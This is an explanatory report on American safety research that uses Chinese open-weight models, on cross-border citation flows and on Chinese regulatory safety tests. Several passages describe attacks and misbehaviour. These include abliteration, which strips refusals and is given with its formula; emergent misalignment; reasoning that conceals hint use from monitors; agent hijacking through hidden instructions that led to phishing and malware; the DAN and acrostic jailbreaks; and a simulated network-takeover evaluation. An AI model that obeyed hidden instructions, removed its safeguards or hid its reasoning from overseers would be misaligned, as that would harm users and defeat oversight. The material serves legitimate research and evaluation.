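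Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in arguing that powerful models belong on the developer's own servers, but its finding is easy to believe. Of GLM-5.3's safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can leave out the screening and monitoring and, as with any open-weight model, train away the refusals.

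## Qwen and DeepSeek weights as research material in the United States

Because the weights of an open-weight model are public, anyone can train out its refusals, and researchers can study how those refusals work. Many of the models that American safety researchers study this way are Chinese, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek.

### What a researcher can do with the weights

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website sees only its replies. Internally, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). A researcher who has the weights can record the activations at every layer and change them while the model runs.

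Andy Arditi and colleagues, a team spread over American and European institutions, did this in 2024 to study refusals. They gave 13 open-weight chatbots harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r, in which the activations shift when the model is about to refuse. With r scaled to a length of 1, this formula removes it from any activation x:

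x′ = x − (x · r) r

If activations had only two numbers, removing the component of x = (3, 4) along r = (1, 0) would leave (0, 4). After this change, the chatbots answered most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities. Adding r made them refuse harmless requests. Six of the 13 models were Chinese, four from the Qwen family and two from the Beijing company 01.AI. People now use the technique, known as abliteration, to strip refusals from new open-weight models.

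*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines the activations in more detail to see how a model's safety behaviour relates to the language of the request. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations down into simpler features, for each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For Google's Gemma 2, it used autoencoders that Google had already published.

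Researchers can also retrain a downloaded model, stop the training halfway, compare the weights before and after, and undo part of the change. OpenAI lets customers retrain some of its closed models, but it never shows them the new weights, and it can reject their data or withdraw the model.

The third advantage of downloaded weights is that they don't change. A company can update the model behind its website without telling anyone, so a jailbreak that worked in March may fail in June, and outsiders can't find out why. But people often compress downloaded models to save memory, and this can change the results. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, compressed several models to 4 bits per weight and scored their answers to jailbreaks for harmfulness. One compression method raised the score of Alibaba's QwQ-32B from 1.24 to 1.72 on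 one set of jailbreaks and lowered that of a small DeepSeek model from 0.70 to 0.10. The apparent gains in safety came largely from models that complied with the attacker's request but failed to give a useful answer. Anyone repeating a safety experiment therefore needs to use the same compression as well as the same model.

### What the weights leave out

Developers who release weights usually withhold the training data, the details of the safety training and their internal test results. If a Qwen model avoids a question about the Tiananmen protests, a researcher may be able to find the direction in its activations responsible for this. But the weights won't show whether Alibaba filtered the subject out of the training text, told raters to mark down answers that discussed it, or used a guard model that flagged those answers.

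Some releases also lack the base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful and cautious chatbot. Comparing it with the finished chatbot shows what that training did. Alibaba did not release base versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 or the largest Qwen3 model, which has important consequences for research, according to Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*.

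*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compares 23 open-weight models at three stages: base model, chatbot and guard. Fourteen belong to the Qwen3 series, which is useful for this work because it is the only family in the study with all three stages at more than one size. Llama has all three at only one size, and OpenAI's gpt-oss has no public base model. For the largest Qwen3, however, the study uses Qwen3-235B-A22B as the base model, although Alibaba had already trained it as a chatbot. At that size, the study apparently compares two chatbots.

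### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 major language models on Hugging Face, the American website where most developers share weights. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million.

As with IBM's robustness library, automatic requests inflate these counts. However, a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy counts as only one download. About three quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

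Chinese developers' lead over American developers was much narrower on a broader count for an earlier period. They accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*).

The most recent figures are larger and harder to interpret. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported this as a six-month total, but CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, describes it as cumulative across all platforms. CCPIT also gives Hugging Face's own counts for 2026, which were about 2.05 billion for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

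Derived models, which others make by retraining or adapting an existing model, are better evidence of use because making one takes work. By Lambert and Brand's count, 69% of new derived models on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama. Alibaba puts the total for Qwen at more than 300,000. Hugging Face counts 151,448, according to Constellation Research, which is still 4.7 times as many as for Llama. Neither total measures how many of the people doing the retraining were American or had any interest in safety.

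### Counts of the models that papers use

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026), of the University of Stuttgart, searched 21 million scientific articles for papers that used language models rather than just mentioning them, and found 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin separates papers that use one family of models from papers that use several. A medical researcher sorting patient records might use one family, while someone testing a new jailbreak would normally try it on several.

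| Model family | Papers using one family, 2026 | Papers using several families, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.0% | 24.4% |

Llama's share of the papers that used several model families was 58.7% in 2024, so Qwen has replaced it as the standard open-weight model within two years. In an earlier count, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Llama was still the most frequently used.

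Much of the growth comes from Chinese researchers. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of those with a Chinese institution used Chinese open weights. Of the papers with no visible link to China, 9.2% used Chinese open weights, up from 0.3% in 2023, and about twice as many (18.5%) used open weights from elsewhere. These estimates are especially shaky for Qwen, because Dunivin could find the country of the first or last author for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

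None of these counts isolates American safety research. A WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 papers from the NeurIPS conference comes closer, at least on nationality. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026), it found that Qwen was part of more than 60 papers with American authors and that Llama was a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions. The Qwen count is low compared with Dunivin's 62.1%, perhaps because WIRED counted only papers in which the model played a large part. The share of American safety papers that use Chinese weights probably lies between Dunivin's two figures for 2026, the 9.2% of outsiders who chose Chinese weights as their only model and the 62.1% of comparison papers that included Qwen. Jailbreak and interpretability papers usually compare several models, so their share is probably nearer the upper figure.

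### Experiments on Qwen and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known safety result involving Qwen came in February 2025 from Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. They retrained chatbots on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security hole. The examples contained nothing else harmful. The researchers then asked the retrained models ordinary questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised Nazis, recommended dangerous drugs to a bored user, or argued that AI should enslave humans.

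On eight selected questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after the retraining, and never before it. Among the open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B behaved most like GPT-4o, but it gave such answers only about 5% of the time. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it for a computer security class. The code therefore can't be the whole cause, and the model seems to learn something about the intentions of an assistant that would hide a security hole.

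GPT-4o produced the most striking results, but outsiders could not examine its internals. A follow-up by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used mainly Qwen2.5-14B. Instead of insecure code, they trained it on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect also appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to retrain on a single graphics card. The group then found a direction in the activations that corresponded to the bad behaviour, much as Arditi and colleagues had for refusals. Removing this direction also suppressed bad answers in models retrained on different data. Finding and removing the direction required access to the weights, but Llama or Gemma would have worked as well as Qwen, and the team reproduced the basic effect in both.

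DeepSeek-R1 was valuable for its visible reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had presumably used the hint, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention that. In these cases, R1's reasoning mentioned the hint 39% of the time and Claude's 25%. A safety team that reads a model's reasoning to catch misconduct would therefore miss a lot. R1 was the obvious comparison because OpenAI's reasoning models showed users only summaries at the time. The researchers needed R1's visible reasoning more than its weights, and could have run the experiment through a website.

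### CAISI's evaluations

The US government also regularly uses Chinese weights. CAISI's first large study of them compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

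One test measured how often agents followed malicious instructions hidden in an email, website or file, an attack known as agent hijacking. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. In a separate test with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Decoder later mistakenly reported the 12-fold figure as a jailbreak result.

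The release was also political. The White House's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also tested the models for agreement with Communist Party narratives, which DeepSeek's models echoed four times as often as the American ones. When CAISI repeated the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

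The security gap was probably real, and some of the evidence for it comes from Chinese researchers. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 open-weight models, found that the three safest were the two sizes of gpt-oss and one Qwen3 model. Because all the models were open-weight, hidden filters can't explain why gpt-oss did well. The Qwen result is also a reason not to generalise from DeepSeek to Chinese models as a group.

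Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, made a different objection in July 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were again causing alarm in Washington. Sacks argued that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model, Semafor reports. This is a good answer to the worry that data will end up in China. But a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email is in the weights, so it remains when the model runs on a server in the United States.

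### How CAISI measured an eight-month gap

DeepSeek and CAISI publicly disagreed about how capable V4 Pro was when DeepSeek released it in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, but CAISI (2026) rated it level with GPT-5, then eight months old.

CAISI combined its tests with item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

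pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 additional points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

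The disagreement seems to come from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap was much wider on two tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus's 60% on rewriting programs in another language, and 46% to 63% on abstract puzzles. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers can leave out tests on which they do badly. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, which guards against leaving out unfavorable ones. However, outsiders can't check results on secret questions, so DeepSeek can't show that the tests were unfair.

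In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. But in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI tests open-weight models by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, rather than using the developer's service. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed version with 8 bits per weight because Z.ai appears to serve the same version to its customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up.

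By July 2026, the previous year's hijacking result no longer held for the best Chinese model. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, chose the most effective for each kind of task, and never succeeded. It then used a program to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones.

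GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked for working attack code without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hijacking or refusals to compare with these. On coding, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

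The comparison of refusals is uneven because the American models ran with their companies' filters on, as the public gets them, while GLM-5.2 ran as bare weights. CAISI acknowledges that results from Z.ai's own service might differ. The comparison is useful to an American company that wants to run GLM-5.2 itself, but it is less informative about how carefully Z.ai trained the model.

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. The arrangements for hosting the model allowed only some of the usual tests. One was a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary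 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a route to the end.

On 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block its attempts. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so others can now run the tests that the two institutes could not.

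### Whether this counts as Chinese safety research

The use of Qwen in American laboratories is strong evidence of uptake, but Americans are mostly taking up a research tool. Betley and colleagues designed the insecure-code experiment, wrote the questions and interpreted the answers, while Alibaba supplied one of the models tested, so the result is not Chinese safety research.

Released weights contribute more clearly to safety research when the safety work is in the weights themselves. An American who installs Qwen3Guard is using judgements that Alibaba's team built into it. Someone who traces how a Qwen chatbot refuses requests learns something about Alibaba's safety training, even without the training recipe. Alibaba also particularly helped researchers by releasing matched base models and guard models in several sizes, although its main motive was presumably to win developers.

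Knowledge also goes back to China. Betley's paper is public, and so are CAISI's reports, which describe weaknesses in models from Z.ai and Moonshot. CAISI has also published some of its test questions. Chinese developers can use this material to improve their next releases, which Americans may then download.

Some studies are hard to assign to a single country. Yang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, tested a model that Meta had built in California and DeepSeek had retrained in Hangzhou to reason like R1. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether its answers were harmful. Americans who read the paper benefit from Chinese safety research that relied on models from two American companies.

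American dependence on Qwen is also limited, because Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss could replace it in many experiments, though less conveniently. Americans would also keep the copies they already have, but old models lose value as the technology advances. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that the Chinese government's support for open releases may not last, and a US ban would also disrupt American laboratories that use the models. Losing access would first affect safety experiments that compare a model before and after its safety training, because few other developers release versions from all the stages.

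## Citations, borrowed benchmarks and people: the flow in each direction

Download counts show which Chinese models people run, but not whether American researchers read Chinese work or how far Chinese researchers still rely on American work. Citations are the usual evidence for that. They are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a country that publishes a great deal will cite and be cited often, whatever anyone thinks of its research.

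### Comparing citations with chance

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, set out a simple benchmark. If researchers paid no attention to nationality, each country would supply a share of the citations equal to its share of the world's papers:

expected citations from country J to country I = all citations that I receives × J's share of the world's papers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 safety papers, 400 of them American and 300 Chinese. The American papers receive 6,000 citations and the Chinese papers 2,000.

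| Direction (invented figures) | Expected | Actual | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| American papers citing Chinese ones | 2,000 × 40% = 800 | 200 | 0.25 |
| Chinese papers citing American ones | 6,000 × 30% = 1,800 | 900 | 0.50 |

Chinese authors cite American papers 4.5 times as often as American authors cite Chinese papers. Part of the gap exists because American papers are cited more by everyone. Chinese authors cite American work at half the rate expected by chance, and American authors cite Chinese work at a quarter of the rate expected by chance, so the adjusted gap is a factor of two.

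The adjusted figures are good for finding out whether two groups of researchers avoid each other, but the raw figures of 900 and 200 are better for measuring uptake. If American papers are popular because they contain ideas that everyone needs, the adjustment removes part of the flow of knowledge that the figures are supposed to measure.

Researchers also use such benchmarks to measure home bias, the tendency to cite one's own country's papers more than expected, and they disagree about China. Qiu and colleagues studied 3.75 million articles in leading journals across 20 scientific fields. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, 42.3 percentage points more than China's share of the world's papers would predict. For American articles, the excess was 15.9 points. China's excess had been rising since 2000.

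Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, found the opposite trend. They shuffled the links in a network of about 45 million papers, keeping each paper's publication year and the number of citations it gives and receives. They then divided the actual share of citations to home-country papers by the share in the shuffled network. By this measure, China's home bias is no stronger than that of other large countries and has been falling for about fifteen years.

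Both trends could appear even if Chinese researchers' citation habits never changed. Suppose they are always five times as likely to cite a given Chinese paper as a given foreign one. When China publishes 10% of the world's papers, about 36% of their references will be Chinese, which is 26 points above the share expected by chance, or 3.6 times that share. When China publishes 30%, about 68% will be Chinese, which is 38 points above the expected share but only 2.3 times it. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share, so they would find home bias rising, while Deng and colleagues divide by it and would find home bias falling. So neither trend is good evidence that Chinese researchers have become more or less willing to read foreign work.

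### Who cites whom in AI

The most direct evidence on AI is old. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined papers from the 2012 to 2021 NeurIPS conferences. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations in American papers. American papers made up 60% of the sample and received 34% of the citations in Chinese papers.

On these figures, the avoidance was mostly American, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as two communities under-citing each other. Chinese papers gave 21% of their citations to Chinese work, so relative to the sample they cited both countries at about the same rate (0.62 for China and 0.57 for the United States). American papers cited American work at a rate of 0.68 and Chinese work at 0.26.

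The sample is poor, though. Only 1,792 of 9,460 papers remained after filtering. Zhao and colleagues dropped 43% of the papers for lack of author information, then removed large companies such as Google and Tencent, along with every paper whose authors worked in more than one region. The affiliations came from a Chinese database that probably covers Chinese authors better. Many of the cited papers also predated the conference papers and came from years when China published less, so the 34% benchmark for Chinese work is too high.

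Citation data for science as a whole show a similar imbalance. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million publications from 2000 to 2022 and estimated how strongly each country favours each other country's work, after allowing for distance and the output of individual cities. Across disciplines, China's tendency to cite American research far exceeded the reverse, and the United States showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research. Other countries became more willing to cite China over the period but still cited it less than the model predicted, while consistently favouring the United States.

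A larger study of AI can't settle the direction. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, used nearly 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. For each year they generated 500 random versions of the world's network of citations, keeping each country's totals the same on average, and measured how far the real number of links fell from the random average:

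z = (actual − expected) / standard deviation

China and the United States have exchanged more citations than any other pair of countries since 2008, but the number has grown more slowly than their output would predict, and the gap widened up to 2021. A z-score expresses such a gap in standard deviations, so if chance predicts 1,000 links with a standard deviation of 100 and the real number is 700, z is −3. Gallo and colleagues add the citations in both directions together, so their result doesn't show which country relies more on the other.

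The evidence from patents is contradictory. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American technology, while American reliance on Chinese inventions is more limited. Stanford HAI reports nearly the reverse, that American filings often cite Chinese patents and Chinese filings cite American ones far less, possibly because American patents usually list many more references, which raises raw citation counts. Patents also cover little of the safety research that universities publish.

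None of these studies isolates safety or robustness, and nobody seems to have published a count that does. The nearest is a comparison by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, covering 2010 to 2019. It found that top American papers were disproportionately about AI ethics and safety, and top Chinese papers disproportionately about surveillance. It does not show who used the papers. The general pattern may not hold for robustness, where China publishes more than the United States and American researchers have more reason to look at its work. It may be stronger for content safety, since much of the Chinese work deals with Chinese slang and rules.

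### Joint papers since 2019

Joint papers carry ideas in both directions, because the researchers exchange them before they publish and both countries get the result. By CSET's count, 24% of the most-cited AI papers from each country in 2019 were US-Chinese collaborations.

That year was probably close to the peak. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies and puts the high point of US-Chinese collaboration in 2019. The share of China's international collaborations that involved American scientists fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter in 2024. ASPI also calculates the intensity of collaboration by dividing the number of joint papers by the geometric average of the two countries' total output, so intensity falls when output grows faster than joint papers. On this measure, collaboration was drifting back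 towards its 2005 level.

AI seems to have followed a similar path. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.4 million AI publications and dated the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021, followed by a split from 2022 to 2025.

Joint papers are still numerous, and Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) describes China as the Western world's leading collaborator on AI. That can be true even as joint papers make up a shrinking share of what the two countries publish.

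ASPI attributes the decline to American policy, above all the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The timing fits, but the pandemic also closed borders a few months after the peak, and China was gaining other partners such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

Some of the lost contact may now run through other countries. Gallo and colleagues found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were growing closer to both China and the United States in AI research. If a Canadian group builds on an attack method from a Chinese paper and an American group then builds on the Canadian paper, a count of direct links between China and the United States will not include that connection.

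### Borrowed benchmarks and frameworks

The references in *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese safety paper, show the borrowing more concretely. Researchers from the speech-technology company iFLYTEK, a related security company, Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published the paper's test, C-SafeQA, in September. They wanted to measure how often Chinese chatbots give harmful answers in Chinese and how often guard models detect them.

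The paper draws on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two English-language tests by mainly American and European researchers. HarmBench judges whether an answer does what a harmful request asked for, rather than just checking it for phrases like "I can't help". JailbreakBench lets researchers compare attacks and defences under the same conditions. Yang and colleagues credit both with establishing success criteria based on the answer, and C-SafeQA also labels answers instead of questions. Some of the jailbreaks it uses, such as "DAN", in which the chatbot plays a character without rules, first spread among English-speaking users.

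Four of the seven guard models the team tested came from American companies or research groups: Meta's Llama Guard 4, Nvidia's NemoGuard, the Allen Institute's WildGuard, and PolyGuard. The other three were Chinese. This is only one paper, but the team probably could not have written it without the American work.

The team wrote 538 questions from an internal list of 269 risks rather than taking questions from the West. It then disguised its own questions in 21 ways to make another 8,877. Four Chinese chatbots gave harmful answers to 0.9–3.4% of the plain questions and 12–30% of the disguised ones.

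The results could also be useful to the American developers whose guards the team tested. On the disguised questions, WildGuard caught 23% of the harmful answers and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard caught 64%, although YuFeng-XGuard also raised about four times as many false alarms on safe answers. None of the seven guards caught more than about 26% of the harmful answers written as acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out something forbidden. The team has published the chatbots' answers and each guard's verdicts, so Meta and Nvidia can look up what their products missed, but it has kept the templates for disguising questions private.

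An American developer would not agree with all of C-SafeQA's labels. In one example, the user asks for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers. The chatbot translates it accurately, but C-SafeQA labels the answer unsafe because it has no health warning. Some of the American guards' apparent misses may be disagreements of this kind.

The evidence that American work borrows from China also consists of examples. Roblox's guard and DynaGuard were trained partly on Peking University's BeaverTails, IBM tested its guards on it, and Nvidia used Qwen models to write training text. These four cases were chosen because they involve Chinese material, so they can't show how common such borrowing is in American safety work. They do show that borrowed material now goes into finished products.

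Risk frameworks have mostly spread from West to East. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that specified which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI describes as similar to frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. The laboratory's yellow and red lines serve much the same purpose as the thresholds in the Western policies.

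Western companies published their frameworks first, but the Shanghai version was not simply a copy, because Chinese scientists had helped develop some of the thinking behind it. By then, Chinese, American and Canadian scientists had met four times in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they called for red lines that AI systems must not cross. The Shanghai meeting that month produced a joint statement whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse.

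### Researchers who move

A researcher who moves brings skills that papers don't describe, such as how to tell whether an attack has failed or the program running it has a bug. Zhao and colleagues point out that some American laboratories consist largely or entirely of Chinese international students. Their papers count as American, so citation counts hide much of what the United States gains from Chinese universities. The same students may return to China with American training and contacts, and the resulting work then counts as Chinese.

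DeepSeek depended less on this route than many people assumed. A study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford found that the company's researchers had trained almost entirely in China, according to The Decoder. The study also describes a "reverse brain drain" of Chinese researchers who return to China after time in the United States.

Moving abroad seems to change whom researchers work with more than whom they cite. Wu and colleagues compared 8,179 scientists who moved abroad once with similar scientists who stayed put. After the move, collaboration with the old country dropped sharply and collaboration with the new one kept rising, but the movers' citation patterns changed only slightly. China was not among the five most common countries of origin, so the result may not apply well to Chinese scientists in America. If it does, a Tsinghua graduate who moves to California will soon write mostly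 with Americans, and the ties that carry knowledge between the two countries will weaken unless new graduates keep arriving.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers of all kinds moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. The twelve-month rolling average of the net flow, arrivals minus departures, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The United States still has far more AI researchers and developers than any other country in the data, about 220,500 compared with India's 50,500.

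The data cover AI talent outside China, however. They may miss many people who move straight from Beijing to California, and they can't show how many return to China. The drop is therefore evidence that the United States attracts fewer foreign AI researchers in general. It is plausible, given the political climate, that Chinese safety researchers have stopped coming, but that is a guess.

### Whether the flow is still mainly outward

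Citation studies consistently show that China uses American research more than the United States uses Chinese research, which suggests that research flows mainly from the West to China. The order of events also supports this, since HarmBench came before C-SafeQA and Anthropic's policy came before the Shanghai framework. Material can keep flowing after its owners withdraw it. Duke University stopped supplying a dataset for tracking people across several cameras because the researchers had not obtained consent from the students they filmed, but Zhao and colleagues found that researchers in China kept using it.

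Members of Congress also say that American taxpayers pay for some of the research that flows to China. Investigators for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in September 2025 that about 1,400 papers published in the previous two years had acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research. ASPI notes that Congress has pushed to revive the China Initiative, citing Chinese ambitions to steal American research.

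The committee's figures are a serious argument about research security, but they show little about which way knowledge flowed. Both sides of a joint paper get its results, and the committee counted papers across all the fields that the Pentagon funds without measuring what the Americans learned from their partners. If the work was going to appear in a public journal anyway, Chinese defence engineers could have read it without a Chinese co-author. The co-author also gains skills and unpublished details, and that gain may be large, but a count of papers can't measure it. The China Initiative's record doesn't show much theft. According to ASPI, it mainly prosecuted academics who had failed to disclose Chinese ties when they applied for federal grants.

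A better reply to the outward case is that its evidence is out of date. Zhao and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Wu and colleagues' in 2022, before Qwen became the standard open-weight model and before China apparently overtook the United States in responsible AI papers. Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year had 64 American and 33 Chinese entries for 2021, and 46 American and 41 Chinese for 2024. The list doesn't show who cited the papers, but if American researchers' citation habits hadn't changed, they would be ignoring a good deal of prominent Chinese work.

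Citations are also a poor measure of how much people use a tool. A laboratory cites a guard model once, no matter how heavily it relies on the model, and a company that uses one may publish nothing. Chinese safety work reaches Americans largely as data, guard models and model weights, so citation counts probably understate that flow more than they do the flow of American ideas to China.

Some people also argue that low American citation reflects neglect rather than low quality. Deng and colleagues cite a study that found American researchers cite Chinese papers less than papers from other countries, even when the quality is similar. If so, Americans are missing useful research. But this strengthens the outward case on uptake, because a good paper transfers no knowledge to the United States if nobody there reads it.

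## What limits the flow: unpublished work, language and law

Much Chinese safety testing never reaches American researchers because it is never published. Companies do it to satisfy a regulator and send the results only to the regulator.

### Tests that only the regulator sees

Since August 2023, any company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot able to sway public opinion has had to assess its safety and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, specifies the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, tests the chatbot on at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. It also writes at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group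 and no more than 5% of the second.

The regulator publishes the names of the services that pass (346 by the end of March 2025) but not their scores, so readers of the list can't tell a chatbot that gave 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions from one that gave none.

Some of this material would be useful abroad. Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values", and even that heading covers terrorism and obscenity as well as subversion of state power. The other risks include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The questions that a chatbot should answer would also be useful, because they help detect excessive refusal, a problem Alibaba ran into when it trained a chatbot with its guard model. But a Chinese company would find it awkward to publish a set of questions about overthrowing the state, and companies have the usual commercial reasons for keeping test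 results private.

The approval also covers a service rather than model weights. A company can pass with the help of keyword filters that aren't part of the weights, so even an American who obtained the full test results would have to test the downloaded model.

Western companies have become more secretive too. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

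About half of that last fall comes from a change in the companies the index covers. Four of the 13 in 2025 were new and averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged 49. The team also rewrote many of the criteria, which may explain part of the fall from 58 to 49. But some individual scores, such as Meta's, which went from 60 to 31, dropped too far for new criteria to be a likely explanation.

For overall transparency, Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32 in 2025, not far from Meta's 31 and OpenAI's 35 and well above xAI's 14. Chinese companies seem to disclose about as much overall as their large American competitors, but they are more secretive about safety tests, as their silence in the Future of Life Institute's survey suggests.

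### Papers in Chinese

Chinese researchers write most of their best-known AI papers in English because the leading conferences require it. Government institutes, standards bodies, students writing dissertations and domestic journals such as the *Journal of Software* mostly use Chinese. In 2020 the science ministry encouraged publication in domestic journals by telling evaluators that at least a third of the papers a researcher submits for assessment should come from them, although some of these journals publish in English.

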